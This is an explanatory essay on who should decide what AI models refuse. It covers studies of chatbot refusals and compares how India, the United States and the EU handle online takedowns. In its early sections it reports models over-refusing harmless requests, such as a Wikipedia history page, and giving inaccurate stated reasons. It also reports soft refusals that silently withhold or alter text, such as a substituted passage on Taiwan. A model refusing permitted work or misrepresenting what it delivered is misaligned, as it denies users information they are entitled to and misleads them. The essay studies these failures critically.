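# Who should decide what an AI model refuses: developers, public authorities or users

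## What a model refusal is and who sets it now

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, refuse some requests. A refusal is a model's failure to do what a user asked because of a rule, a trained disposition or a filter, rather than a lack of ability. Companies build in refusals to requests for help with, say, making nerve gas or abusing children, and hardly anyone objects to those. For many other requests, people disagree over whether an answer would hurt anyone, and therefore over whether the company that makes the model, a public authority or the user should decide.

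For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's GPT-5 the text of about 3,100 Wikipedia pages and asked it to repeat each one. In the round of 2 September 2025, GPT-5 refused two pages that it had not refused before, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Its replies cited "potentially dangerous procedural details" and "detailed medical instructions or dosages". GPT-5 refused only about 1.2 per cent of the pages, but the refusal of "History of abortion" was repeatable. In a follow-up test, OpenAI's models refused all 100 requests for that page and none of the 100 requests for a control page, "Skilled worker".

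Anyone can read the abortion page on Wikipedia. A model's refusal to repeat it makes sense only if the details in a history article could injure somebody and that risk outweighs the loss to a student who wanted the text, and neither of these is a technical fact. OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion, so Dai and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. They point out that Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication that same week.

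### Where the judgment enters

A developer can first limit what a model answers when choosing its training data, by leaving out material it thinks dangerous. The model is then unable to answer, which is not strictly a refusal, though it still results from a judgment about harm. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026), condensing an earlier taxonomy, classes gaps in training data as "cannot" refusals, separate from the "should not" refusals that come from safety or policy. The distinction is less clear inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examines open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect, and reports that both kinds of refusal share a dominant internal signal.

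The next stage is training on preferred answers, which El Touny describes in two steps. First, people or other models write sample requests with ideal responses, which the model learns to imitate. Then reviewers, who may also be people or models, rank two possible answers to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that ranks higher. If reviewers prefer a polite "no" to a frank answer about drug doses, the model becomes inclined to decline, and it may then decline requests that no reviewer ever saw. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges more generally that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with the company's rules, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations.

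OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the *Model Spec* (2025). Dozens of employees have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Customers cannot override the hard rules, but they can change the defaults, which are more numerous. For example, a request for help with a bomb runs into a hard rule, while a user who wants the model to insult them in fun can set aside the default against abuse. The *Model Spec* also lists protecting OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm" among the company's aims, so a refusal may protect the company rather than the user or a stranger.

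OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy of authority "fundamentally unchanged". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays the company's summary, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, businesses direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, which the company calls a constitution, as putting more weight on character and virtue than on rules of action.

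The businesses in that summary are a fourth source of refusals. A bank or school that builds a product on another company's model adds its own instructions, which can bar the model from discussing whole subjects. (OpenAI calls these customers "developers". More commonly, and less confusingly, "developer" means the company that makes the model, and the customers are called "deploying businesses".) Users typically see only their own messages and the model's replies. As OpenAI acknowledges, they may not know that the business or OpenAI has given the model any instructions.

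Finally, separate programs called filters check what goes into a model and what comes out. OpenAI's moderation endpoint scores text for categories such as violence, sexual content and self-harm, and earlier research that Dai and colleagues draw on suggests that ChatGPT users see an answer only if it passes this filter. The filter flags a broad range of text. Of the Wikipedia text it flagged, 81.5 per cent was flagged for violence, including a biographical passage on the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. When a filter steps in, the user may get only an error message. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a published article and a report on Israel's use of AI in the war in Gaza, and got a notice about "blocked content" that gave no reason and did not identify who had blocked it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all wrote the summaries.

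The published rules do not cover this layer. In February 2025 OpenAI said that one section of the Model Spec, "Stay in bounds", covered every reason it intended its models to have for refusing. But the Spec, as OpenAI said a year later, describes "the model, not the entire product". Monitoring and enforcement lie outside it, so knowing the Spec is not enough to predict every refusal.

### Full refusals and soft refusals

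In a full refusal, the model provides nothing the user asked for and usually says so. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to 16 models. They sorted the 3,200 results by what each one delivered rather than what the model announced, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or the reverse. Models complied fully in 17 per cent of cases and partly in 4 per cent. In 77 per cent they replied without complying, and in 2 per cent a filter blocked the request and no reply from the model appeared.

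A soft refusal is harder to spot because the answer appears to comply but leaves out or replaces what the user asked for. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tells its human evaluators to count as a refusal any response that "appears superficially helpful but ultimately withholds the core information requested". Dai and colleagues collected several kinds. GPT-5 offered to repeat a text with the graphic parts cut. Some models agreed to repeat a page in full but stopped partway. When the researchers asked DeepSeek's Chinese-built model to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it produced a different passage that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

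Dai and colleagues regard these techniques as deceptive, but developers have a case for at least some of them. Li and colleagues cite research in which users disliked a bare "no" more than a reply that gave safe general information and withheld the dangerous details. The two assessments differ mostly because of disclosure, since users know to look elsewhere for the full text only if they are told that a summary has replaced it. Dai and colleagues also left soft refusals out of their refusal rates, so a model that moves from open refusals to soft ones will look more permissive in such figures than it is.

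### Why the stated reason is poor evidence

Models often give a reason when they refuse. Of the replies that Li and colleagues classed as refusals, 70 per cent cited ethics or harm, 6 per cent cited the company's policy, 1 per cent cited a lack of ability and 23 per cent gave no reason. These stated reasons are unreliable as explanations, because their wording is itself a product of training and, where researchers have checked them against models' behaviour, they have matched it poorly.

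The reasons a model gives for refusing can be inconsistent with how models respond elsewhere, and length is the best example. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8 per cent of its refusals to repeat Wikipedia pages. One of those pages, "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", is long, but Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 cases in which models had repeated longer articles. When they cut the rejected texts to 19,000 characters and tried again, some were still refused on grounds of length. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence permits copying with attribution, or events after the model's training had ended, although models repeated many equally recent pages.

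*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) found a different mismatch. Pattison wrote requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and models refused 75.4 per cent of them. In most cases (57.5 per cent) the models engaged with the considerations that undermined the rule but declined anyway, so the moral reasoning they wrote out did not drive the refusal.

Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four such open-source models and showed that the written reasoning does influence whether the model refuses. When they held a piece of reasoning fixed, the outcome varied much less. This helps researchers more than users, who may not be able to see the reasoning. OpenAI, for example, has at times shown users a summary of its models' reasoning, but otherwise only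 the sentence or two at the end.

### One model, two interfaces

If filters and hidden instructions matter, the same model should behave differently depending on how people access it. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2025 for their paper *Dual Standards*. They sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and to GPT-5, once through the programming interface (the API, which software uses to call a model) and once through the public chat page. Two of the researchers and two AI judges compared each pair of answers. The table shows how many of the 100 statements each judge found were handled more restrictively by one interface than the other.

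| Judge | Gemini, chat page stricter | Gemini, API stricter | ChatGPT, chat page stricter | ChatGPT, API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Every judge rated the chat page as stricter, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The human annotators found a difference of two statements per model, which could easily be chance. A model can refuse a request on one run and grant it on the next, and the researchers collected only one answer per statement from each interface. The judges also agreed only weakly (no pair scored above 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the study included no harmless statements for comparison.

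The data do show that answers differ between the chat page and the API. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on its chat page as through its API, while Gemini's were shorter on its chat page. Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the companies apply different moderation policies to the two interfaces, but concede that they cannot tell from outside whether the differences come from a deliberate policy or are a technical side effect.

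### Three classes of request

Much confusion about refusals comes from treating requests that raise different problems as if they were alike. For some requests, the law forbids the answer itself, as it does with sexual images of children. Which answers are illegal depends on the country. Chinese law requires AI companies to produce content that reflects "core socialist values", and Dai and colleagues accept that many of DeepSeek's refusals can be understood as compliance with that law.

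Other requests are lawful but harmful, meaning that no law forbids the answer but many people think it dangerous or offensive. Keller, in *Regulating platform risk and design*, calls such speech "lawful but awful" and argues that every legal system that respects human rights inevitably protects some of it. The category is especially broad in the United States, where the Constitution protects a great deal of speech that most Americans find unacceptable. European debates often use "harmful" for this category to distinguish it from "illegal", though some writers use "harmful" to cover both. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and its guidance is that the model should write the plan without lecturing the user on ethics.

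Some requests are harmless but look harmful to a model or filter. Researchers call them pseudo-harmful, and a request about the Biden family's car accident is one example. Refusing such a request is over-refusal, which means refusing something that the standard in use would allow. Every refusal of a lawful but harmful request is an over-refusal if the standard is the law, but only some are if it is the developer's policy.

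People also disagree about how to classify a given request. A historian would call "History of abortion" harmless, but GPT-5's reply treated it as dangerous. Whoever classifies requests therefore decides much of what the model refuses.

### Terms from an older dispute, and the four candidates

The vocabulary for arguing about that power comes largely from disputes over social networks and search engines. Lawyers call these services intermediaries because they carry, store or find what other people have written. A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields an intermediary from liability for its users' content, often on conditions. A common one is that the service must act once it has actual knowledge of unlawful material. Legal systems differ on whether a complaint, an official notice or only a court order creates that knowledge. Over-removal, the counterpart of over-refusal, means taking down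 posts that the law allows.

Private censorship is a company's own decision to suppress lawful speech. It is called collateral censorship when the company suppresses someone's speech because it fears liability for it. Dai and colleagues use this term when they discuss GPT-5's refusal to repeat the Wikipedia page on the "Weinstein effect", which names people accused of sexual misconduct; the reply included a warning that the allegations "could be defamatory". Jawboning is informal government pressure on a company to suppress or alter speech, without a binding order. Keller discusses a letter that comes close to jawboning, in which the EU commissioner Thierry Breton demanded that the social network X mitigate the risks of an interview with Donald Trump. Other Commission authorities publicly censured him for sending it. Legal process, the usual contrast, is a decision under published law by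 a court or other authorised body, with reasons and a way to challenge it. Users generally cannot tell which of these is behind a refusal.

Four groups could decide what a model refuses. Legislatures and courts would define in published law what a model must not provide, and leave the rest open. Ministries and regulators would issue directions to developers under powers granted by a legislature. Developers, who largely make the decision today, would continue to do so through training, filters and a usage policy, which is their published rules on what people may use a model for. Users would choose for themselves, within the law, what a model declines to do for them.

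## How India, the United States and the European Union decide what online services must remove

Legislatures and courts have argued for three decades about who should decide what people may post on social networks and other online services. India gives officials most of that power. The United States leaves nearly all of it to the companies, except on copyright and a few other subjects. In the European Union, the company usually decides first, and the losing side can appeal outside the company. Lawyers disagree about whether any of these laws covers what a chatbot writes, but much of the argument over what AI models should refuse starts from them.

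### India: an official's notice

On 21 July 2024 an official at the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a unit of the Home Ministry, sent the social network X a notice about a single post. The Karnataka High Court (2025) reproduced the notice in its judgment in *X Corp v. Union of India*. The official wrote that certain accounts were spreading "inappropriate content" and misleading statements that could lead to communal disharmony. He cited the offence of promoting enmity between groups and gave the post's address, but he did not quote the post or identify the misleading statement. He told X to disable the post immediately, and at most within 36 hours, or risk losing its safe harbour from liability for users' posts.

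No court had looked at the post, and the notice did not provide for telling its author. Fourteen months later, the judge complained that X still had not complied.

The official's leverage came from Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000, India's safe harbour. Under clause (3)(b), an intermediary loses that protection if it fails to act quickly after "receiving actual knowledge, or on being notified by the appropriate Government or its agency" that someone is using material on its service to commit an unlawful act. A company that loses the safe harbour can be prosecuted or sued over a user's post, though the prosecutor or claimant would still have to prove the case. Under rules issued in 2021, the compliance officer of a large social network can also be personally liable.

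The Supreme Court decided what counts as actual knowledge in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). Police had arrested two young women over a post criticising the shutdown of their city, and one of them had only "liked" it, according to WILMAP's *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, No. 167/2012*, an entry in Stanford's database of intermediary law. The court struck down Section 66A, the offence the police had used, because terms such as "annoyance" and "inconvenience" were too vague to be a reasonable limit on speech. (Police went on booking people under it anyway, according to an article that the Karnataka court quotes.)

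The same judgment narrowed Section 79. If any complaint could create actual knowledge, the company would have to judge whether each complainant was right, and it would risk its safe harbour every time it left a post up. The Supreme Court thought this was too much to ask of services like Google and Facebook, which receive millions of requests. It therefore read "actual knowledge" to mean knowledge of a court order or government notification, so a private complaint no longer triggers the duty to remove. The order or notification must stay within the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution allows limits on speech, such as public order, defamation and incitement to an offence.

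That left unclear whether any authorised official may send such a notification or whether the government must follow the blocking procedure in Section 69A of the same Act, and X's case depends on the answer.

Section 69A lets the central government order content blocked when it considers this necessary for India's sovereignty, defence or security, for friendly relations with foreign states or for public order, or to prevent incitement to related offences. Under rules from 2009, a committee of officials from several ministries examines the request, and the government must make reasonable efforts to find the author or the intermediary and hear them. An officer of at least joint secretary rank issues the order, and a second committee reviews it later. In an emergency, the government can block content before the examination and hearing. The Supreme Court upheld Section 69A in 2015 because of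 these safeguards, although both committees consist entirely of executive officials and the rules keep requests and orders confidential.

The government turned to Section 79 for defamation, obscenity and fraud, which are not on the Section 69A list. In October 2023 the IT ministry invited other ministries and the states to appoint officers who could send takedown notices under the laws they administer, and it supplied a template. The railways chose their executive director for information and publicity, and the army its directorate of strategic communication. Police forces in most states named officers too.

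A year later the Home Ministry opened Sahyog ("cooperation"), a portal that carries these notices to the companies. By March 2025, agencies from 28 states, five union territories and six central ministries had joined, as had 38 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Telegram. The government told the court that police often could not find a working contact address for a company. Companies had complained of duplicate notices, notices with too little detail to assess, and senders whose authority they could not verify. A single portal should help with some of these problems. Early use was light. SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement* reports that a freedom-of-information request by the digital rights group found 179 requests to nine of the 66 companies then registered.

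### The ruling against X

X refused to join and asked the Karnataka High Court to declare that only Section 69A empowers the government to block content. Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the petition on 24 September 2025. He held that a foreign company cannot invoke freedom of speech under Article 19, which the Constitution reserves for citizens. He said *Shreya Singhal* applied only to the 2011 rules, which the government had since replaced. He treated Section 79 as a separate mechanism that did not need what he called the "rigamarole of procedure" in Section 69A, because the harm would be done before the procedure ended. He also rejected the claim that officers acted on a whim, because their notices cited offences in the criminal code.

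This last argument is weak because an officer who cites an offence has made an accusation, and whether the post fits the offence is still in dispute. The judge also accepted the government's submission that binding blocking orders can come only under Section 69A, and he called Sahyog "a digital post office of sorts". That is hard to reconcile with his ruling that an intermediary "has no choice but to obey" the officers' orders.

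He had better evidence against X. The company's transparency report for August 2025 showed 31 grievances about child sexual exploitation and no action on any. An account named "Supreme Court of Karnataka" stayed up until the government's lawyer presented it during the hearings, then disappeared within minutes. Anyone who wants companies to make these judgments has to explain such cases.

SFLC.in criticises the ruling on two main grounds. The first is that only the subordinate rules have changed since 2015, while Sections 69A and 79, on which *Shreya Singhal* rests, have not. The second is that the judge heard the lawyer for DigiPub, an association of 92 digital news publishers that had joined the case on X's side, but never answered DigiPub's argument. DigiPub had pointed out that its members are citizens, so the objection to a foreign company's rights did not apply to them. SFLC.in concludes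 that the judge approved a parallel system that sidesteps the safeguards of Section 69A.

X appealed to a two-judge bench of the same court, which in March 2026 called on the government to respond (James, 2026, *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal*). The Quint reported that the bench scheduled DigiPub's appeal alongside X's for 11 June. The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over both appeals and two similar cases in Bombay, and on 22 July the Supreme Court stayed all four (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). The Bombay judges afterwards adjourned their cases indefinitely (Free Press Journal, *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*).

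The Supreme Court has also stayed a Gujarat case about deepfakes (Jain, *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake*, 2026). In that case, X had asked the Gujarat judges to modify a direction to join Sahyog, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). These stays all apply to pending proceedings and do not suspend the September 2025 ruling, so officials can still rely on it.

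### Three hours, and what the author learns

While the appeals were pending, the government cut the deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three, starting on 20 February 2026 (Bordoloi, *The 3-Hour Countdown*, 2026). *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), by the news agency IANS, cites an official statement that companies must also resolve sensitive user complaints within two hours. Hours matter a great deal to a victim whose intimate pictures are spreading. But a post like the one in the July 2024 notice takes some thought, and three hours is probably not enough for a lawyer to assess it. The officer's view of the law will then usually be the only one considered before the post is removed.

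A short deadline also leaves little time to check who sent the notice. In November 2026 X told the Delhi High Court that notices seeking the takedown of accounts belonging to two digital rights groups, IFF and SFLC.in, supposedly at the request of the Delhi police, were fake. Hindustan Times' *Notices purportedly issued at police's behest for takedown of IFF, SFLC accounts* (2026) reports that the court noted the statement and closed the case. The government can fairly reply that companies may reject notices from anyone but a court or an authorised agency, and that a portal makes authorised notices easier to recognise.

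Since November 2025 the rules have required a senior officer to issue the notice and state its legal basis. In the police, this must be a deputy inspector general or above. The police may not always comply. X told the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta about two police notices against his posts, and he says both came from inspectors, who are several ranks lower. One post showed an activist announcing that he would perform a Hindu ritual at an Islamic seminary. The other, which the police said promoted violence, showed pilgrims blocking a highway. In *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026), Gupta says he rang senior officers in both districts and they knew nothing about the notices.

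Unlike Gupta, many authors do not know who complained about their content. Singh notes from Meta's own figures that the company restricted more than 41,000 items in India in the second half of 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. It is unclear from the total how many of the items were lawful. In December 2026 the IT ministry issued an advisory asking platforms to share takedown notices with affected users, including the action taken and the alleged violation. The advisory does not cover Section 69A orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

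Advisories are requests, but they could become binding. In August an official said the ministry might bring in a proposed rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action (Hindustan Times, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

An author who wants to challenge an official block must generally go to a high court, which takes far more effort than sending the blocking notice did. *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Stand On 'Nehr Who' Plea* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that the satirist Kumar Nayan challenged the blocking of his "Nehr Who" account on X in the Delhi High Court, which asked the government for its position in September 2026.

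Indian companies and their foreign competitors apply their own rules to lawful but harmful speech. The 2021 rules let them remove material voluntarily without losing the safe harbour. A user who disagrees can complain to the company and then to an appeal committee that the central government appoints. Officials are supposed to deal only with illegal content, but the boundary is loose. In the July 2024 notice, they complained of "inappropriate" content. According to SFLC.in's summary of the hearing, the government's lawyer gave "showing the Nation in a poor state" as an example of what the notices target, which is not an obvious crime. The Bombay High Court set one limit in 2024, when it struck down a rule that would have let a government fact-checking unit label online statements about the government's own business as false.

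### United States: the company need not judge at all

On 25 April 1995, six days after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The user told buyers to call "Ken" on a number that belonged to Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran complained to AOL, which said it would remove the advertisement but not post a retraction. More advertisements appeared. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

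Zeran sued AOL for being slow to remove the posts and for failing to screen out new ones. He lost in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), where a federal appeals court applied Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress had passed the year before. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Zeran argued that this protected AOL only until he told it about the posts. The judges disagreed. They reasoned that liability after notice would force a service to make a quick legal judgment about every complaint, and that the service would delete the posts because it could be liable only for leaving them up.

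The Indian Supreme Court had much the same worry eighteen years later but chose a different remedy. In India, a service must remove a post only after a court or an official tells it to, while in the United States it has no duty to remove most kinds of unlawful post. Zeran could in principle have sued whoever wrote the advertisements, but he said AOL's records were too poor to identify them. Some American judges think *Zeran* went too far. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that Congress had barred courts from treating a service as a publisher but had not clearly protected one that knowingly keeps distributing illegal material, as a bookshop might.

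Section 230(c)(2) also protects a service from liability for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", "whether or not such material is constitutionally protected". The company therefore decides what to do about lawful but harmful speech, and an author whose post it deletes has few grounds to sue. The company does not have to give reasons or hear an appeal, although most large platforms do both in some form. Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal criminal law, sex trafficking and intellectual property.

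Copyright has its own removal system, in Section 512 of the Copyright Act. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz put a 29-second video on YouTube of her children dancing to a Prince song. On 4 June Universal, which managed Prince's copyrights, sent YouTube a takedown notice. YouTube removed the video the next day and told Lenz. She sent a counter-notice, then a second one because the first was incomplete. YouTube restored the video in mid-July.

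YouTube did not have to decide whether Lenz had infringed copyright. Under Section 512(c), a host keeps its safe harbour if it removes material "expeditiously" after a valid notice, and a judge considers the dispute only if someone sues. In the notice, the complainant must identify the work and the copy and affirm a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. If the uploader sends a valid counter-notice, the host keeps its protection by restoring the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has sued by then.

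This procedure is quick and cheap for the complainant, who can keep a lawful video offline for weeks. To contest the removal, the person who posted the video must give a name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction, which may deter people who are in the right. A complainant who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement faces a penalty. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, after eight years of litigation, a federal appeals court held that a rightsholder must consider fair use before sending a notice.

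Congress added a second notice system in the Take It Down Act of 2025, for sexual images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI forgeries. A platform must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from that person, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. A platform is not liable if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Karnataka High Court criticized X for obeying the Act in America while resisting takedown notices in India. SFLC.in argues that the comparison fails because Congress defined one narrow type of image and gave enforcement to one agency, while thousands of Indian officers can send notices about anything that breaks any law.

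### Pressure on American companies

American officials cannot order a platform to delete speech that the First Amendment protects, but they can ask. The Supreme Court heard two cases in 2024 about when a government request becomes coercion.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the gun-rights group accused Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, of trying to cut off its insurance. According to the complaint, she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after a school shooting and told them that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She also sent letters urging banks and insurers to reconsider their links with the NRA. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, amounted to a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not threaten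 a private company with enforcement to punish or suppress the speaker's views. To tell the difference, courts look at the official's tone, whether she had power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat and whether she mentioned consequences.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five users sued after White House staff, health officials and the FBI pressed social networks, at times angrily, over posts about Covid-19 and elections. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court dismissed their claims without deciding whether the officials had gone too far, because none of the plaintiffs had shown that a particular official caused a particular restriction and was likely to cause another. Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist whose posts Facebook had restricted, came closest to showing this, but Facebook had begun restricting her before officials made most of the contacts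 she complained of, and had its own reasons for doing so.

The three dissenters thought that Hines had shown enough, and that the majority had taught officials how to censor people discreetly. Their concern has some merit. The NRA could point to a meeting, letters and a regulator with obvious power over the insurers, but a user whose post disappears does not see the emails between the platform and the government, and without them cannot easily prove who decided to remove it.

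### European Union: the company judges and must explain itself

In April 2016 a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens' policy on refugees and called their leader, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". In July Glawischnig-Piesczek asked Facebook to delete the comment, but it did not. In December a Vienna court ordered it to, and Facebook blocked the comment in Austria. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2019 that national courts may also order a host to remove identical and equivalent copies, and that EU law does not stop them from applying such orders worldwide.

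The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the liability rule that governed that dispute. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided that it acts "expeditiously" once it finds out. Unlike in India, a private complaint can give the host this knowledge. Article 16 requires every host to accept complaints electronically, but a complaint counts as knowledge only if a diligent company could see from it that the content was illegal "without a detailed legal examination". A complaint about an image of child abuse would pass that test, but one about an insult to a party leader might well not, because European human rights law protects harsh criticism of politicians. In that case, Facebook could leave the comment up and wait for a court to rule.

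The DSA sets no fixed deadline for handling an ordinary complaint, but the company must decide in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way. A separate 2021 EU regulation requires hosts to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. This deadline is shorter than any in the Indian rules, but it applies to a much smaller class of material.

Most of the DSA's new rules apply after a platform has decided whether to remove something. If Facebook removed the insult today, Article 17 would require it to tell the author why, including the facts it relied on, the law or term of service that the comment broke, whether software made the decision and how to contest it. The author would have at least six months to complain to the company free of charge, and software alone could not decide the complaint (Article 20). If that failed, he could go to any independent dispute settlement body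 that a national regulator has certified (Article 21). The body should normally decide within 90 days, and if it sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees. Glawischnig-Piesczek could use the same two routes if Facebook left the comment up. The smallest platforms do not have to provide for either route.

The dispute body's weakness is that its decisions do not bind the platform, although either side can still go to court. The duty to give reasons has proved easier to enforce. After Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, posted about a proposed EU law on child abuse material, X limited his account's visibility without properly telling him that it had done so or why. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that this breached the DSA. An American user in the same position would probably have had no claim.

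Courts and authorities can also order removals directly under other EU laws or national law, and Article 9 of the DSA sets requirements for these orders. An order must identify the authority, the legal basis and the content, explain why the content is illegal, and describe how the company and the author can challenge it. The company must report what it did and pass the information on to the author. When India's government defended its own notices before the Karnataka High Court, it cited these orders to show that European officials can demand removals too. But the July 2024 notice would not have met the requirements of Article 9, since it contained almost no reasoning and nothing about a right to challenge it.

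The DSA does not require anyone to remove lawful but harmful speech. A platform may ban such speech in its terms, which it must publish and apply with regard to users' fundamental rights. Users whose posts are removed can use the same complaint procedures as for illegal content. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose, including to elections, public health and the protection of minors, and take reasonable steps to reduce them (Articles 34 and 35). The European Commission supervises this and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

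Defenders of the DSA say that these duties do not pressure platforms to delete content, because platforms must also protect freedom of expression. Critics reply that a company facing such a fine will guess what the Commission wants. They have a good example in Breton's letter to X about the Trump interview, although the Commission disowned it.

The three systems differ more over illegal posts than over lawful but harmful ones. In all three, the company ordinarily decides what to do about lawful speech, and the main difference is how much officials can influence that decision.

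| | India | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first judges whether a post is illegal | A court or an authorised official | The company, if it chooses to; for copyright, the complainant's notice is normally enough | The company, after a complaint; a court or authority, if it issues an order |
| Time allowed for removal | Three hours from an order or official notice | No general duty; "expeditiously" for copyright; 48 hours for intimate images | "Expeditiously"; one hour from an official order on terrorist content |
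| How the author can contest removal | Petition to a high court against an official block | Counter-notice for copyright; otherwise whatever the company offers | Complaint to the company, outside dispute body, court |
| Who judges lawful but harmful speech | The company, with appeal to a government-appointed committee | The company | The company, under published terms and with the same appeals as for illegal posts |
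| How officials can influence that judgment | Notices under a loosely drawn idea of illegality | Persuasion, but not coercion | Supervision of how the largest platforms reduce risks |

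## The case for leaving the judgment to legislatures and courts

In India, the United States and the European Union alike, a social network may delete posts that the law allows. People who want legislatures and courts to decide what AI models refuse would deny developers that freedom. On their view, a model should refuse what published law forbids and answer everything else. (The Pentagon's demand that AI suppliers allow "all lawful uses" of their models applies the same rule to a single customer.)

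GPT-5's refusal to repeat the Wikipedia page "History of abortion" helps explain the appeal of leaving such judgments to legislatures and courts. No legislature had voted that the page was dangerous. The reason the model gave may not have been the real one, and a student who wanted the text had nobody to appeal to. Another company's model might have repeated it. If a statute had forbidden the page, voters would have known whom to blame. A court hearing a challenge would have had to give written reasons, and a ruling from the highest court would have bound every developer in the country.

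Authority matters most where people disagree about harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who cannot agree on whether an act is right often still have a recognised way to find out whether it is lawful. By contrast, companies write the documents that govern today's models, with little public input.

Companies also have poor incentives as judges. Keller, who reviewed takedown demands as a lawyer at Google, writes in *Filtering out free speech* that accusers too often make false claims to silence somebody, and that platforms of all sizes often comply. One early study found that most of these false claims came from businesses trying to hurt competitors. Keller therefore welcomes *Shreya Singhal*, which left courts and government agencies to decide which posts are illegal.

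Her argument supports only half of the rule, though. Keller notes that the Indian judgment lets platforms go on enforcing their own terms of service, and a developer could ask for the same freedom. The best reason to deny developers that freedom is probably that a platform's rules protect its other users. People on a social network come across abuse they never asked for, whereas a chatbot's answer ordinarily goes only to the person who requested it. This reason is less convincing when the answer could hurt a third party, and it does not apply to a bank's customer-service bot, which has good reason to stick to banking.

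### From removal orders to refusals

When an Indian court orders X to remove a post, the judge can first read the post and hear from its author. A chatbot writes its answer in seconds, usually for one reader, so no court can rule on it beforehand. A model that refused only under court order would therefore give every forbidden answer at least once.

In the workable version, therefore, the legislature passes a statute describing the forbidden outputs in advance, developers train and filter their models to match, and courts settle disputes afterwards. This leaves more to the developer than a removal order, which names one post at one address, because the developer has to turn the statute's description of a class of outputs into training examples and filter settings. These will also block some lawful requests that resemble the forbidden ones. The developer therefore still makes a judgment, but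 a court can correct it.

A wrongful refusal is hard for a court to correct. In a dispute over a removed post, the judge can examine the post, but a refusal leaves only the request and the model's reply, and the same model might well answer if someone asked again. A court could get round this by looking at refusal rates, for example by having an expert put a few hundred lawful requests to the model and count how many it declines.

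A user who is refused also needs legal grounds to sue. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that users' right to receive information may make some regulation of chatbots illegitimate, so a user might challenge a statute that forbids too much. But Brown notes that liberal thinkers have traditionally understood free speech as protection from government, which is little help against a developer who reads a reasonable statute too broadly. Unless the legislature creates a way to complain about refusals, perhaps modelled on the complaint procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act, most users will have no appeal.

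### Laws that already forbid particular outputs

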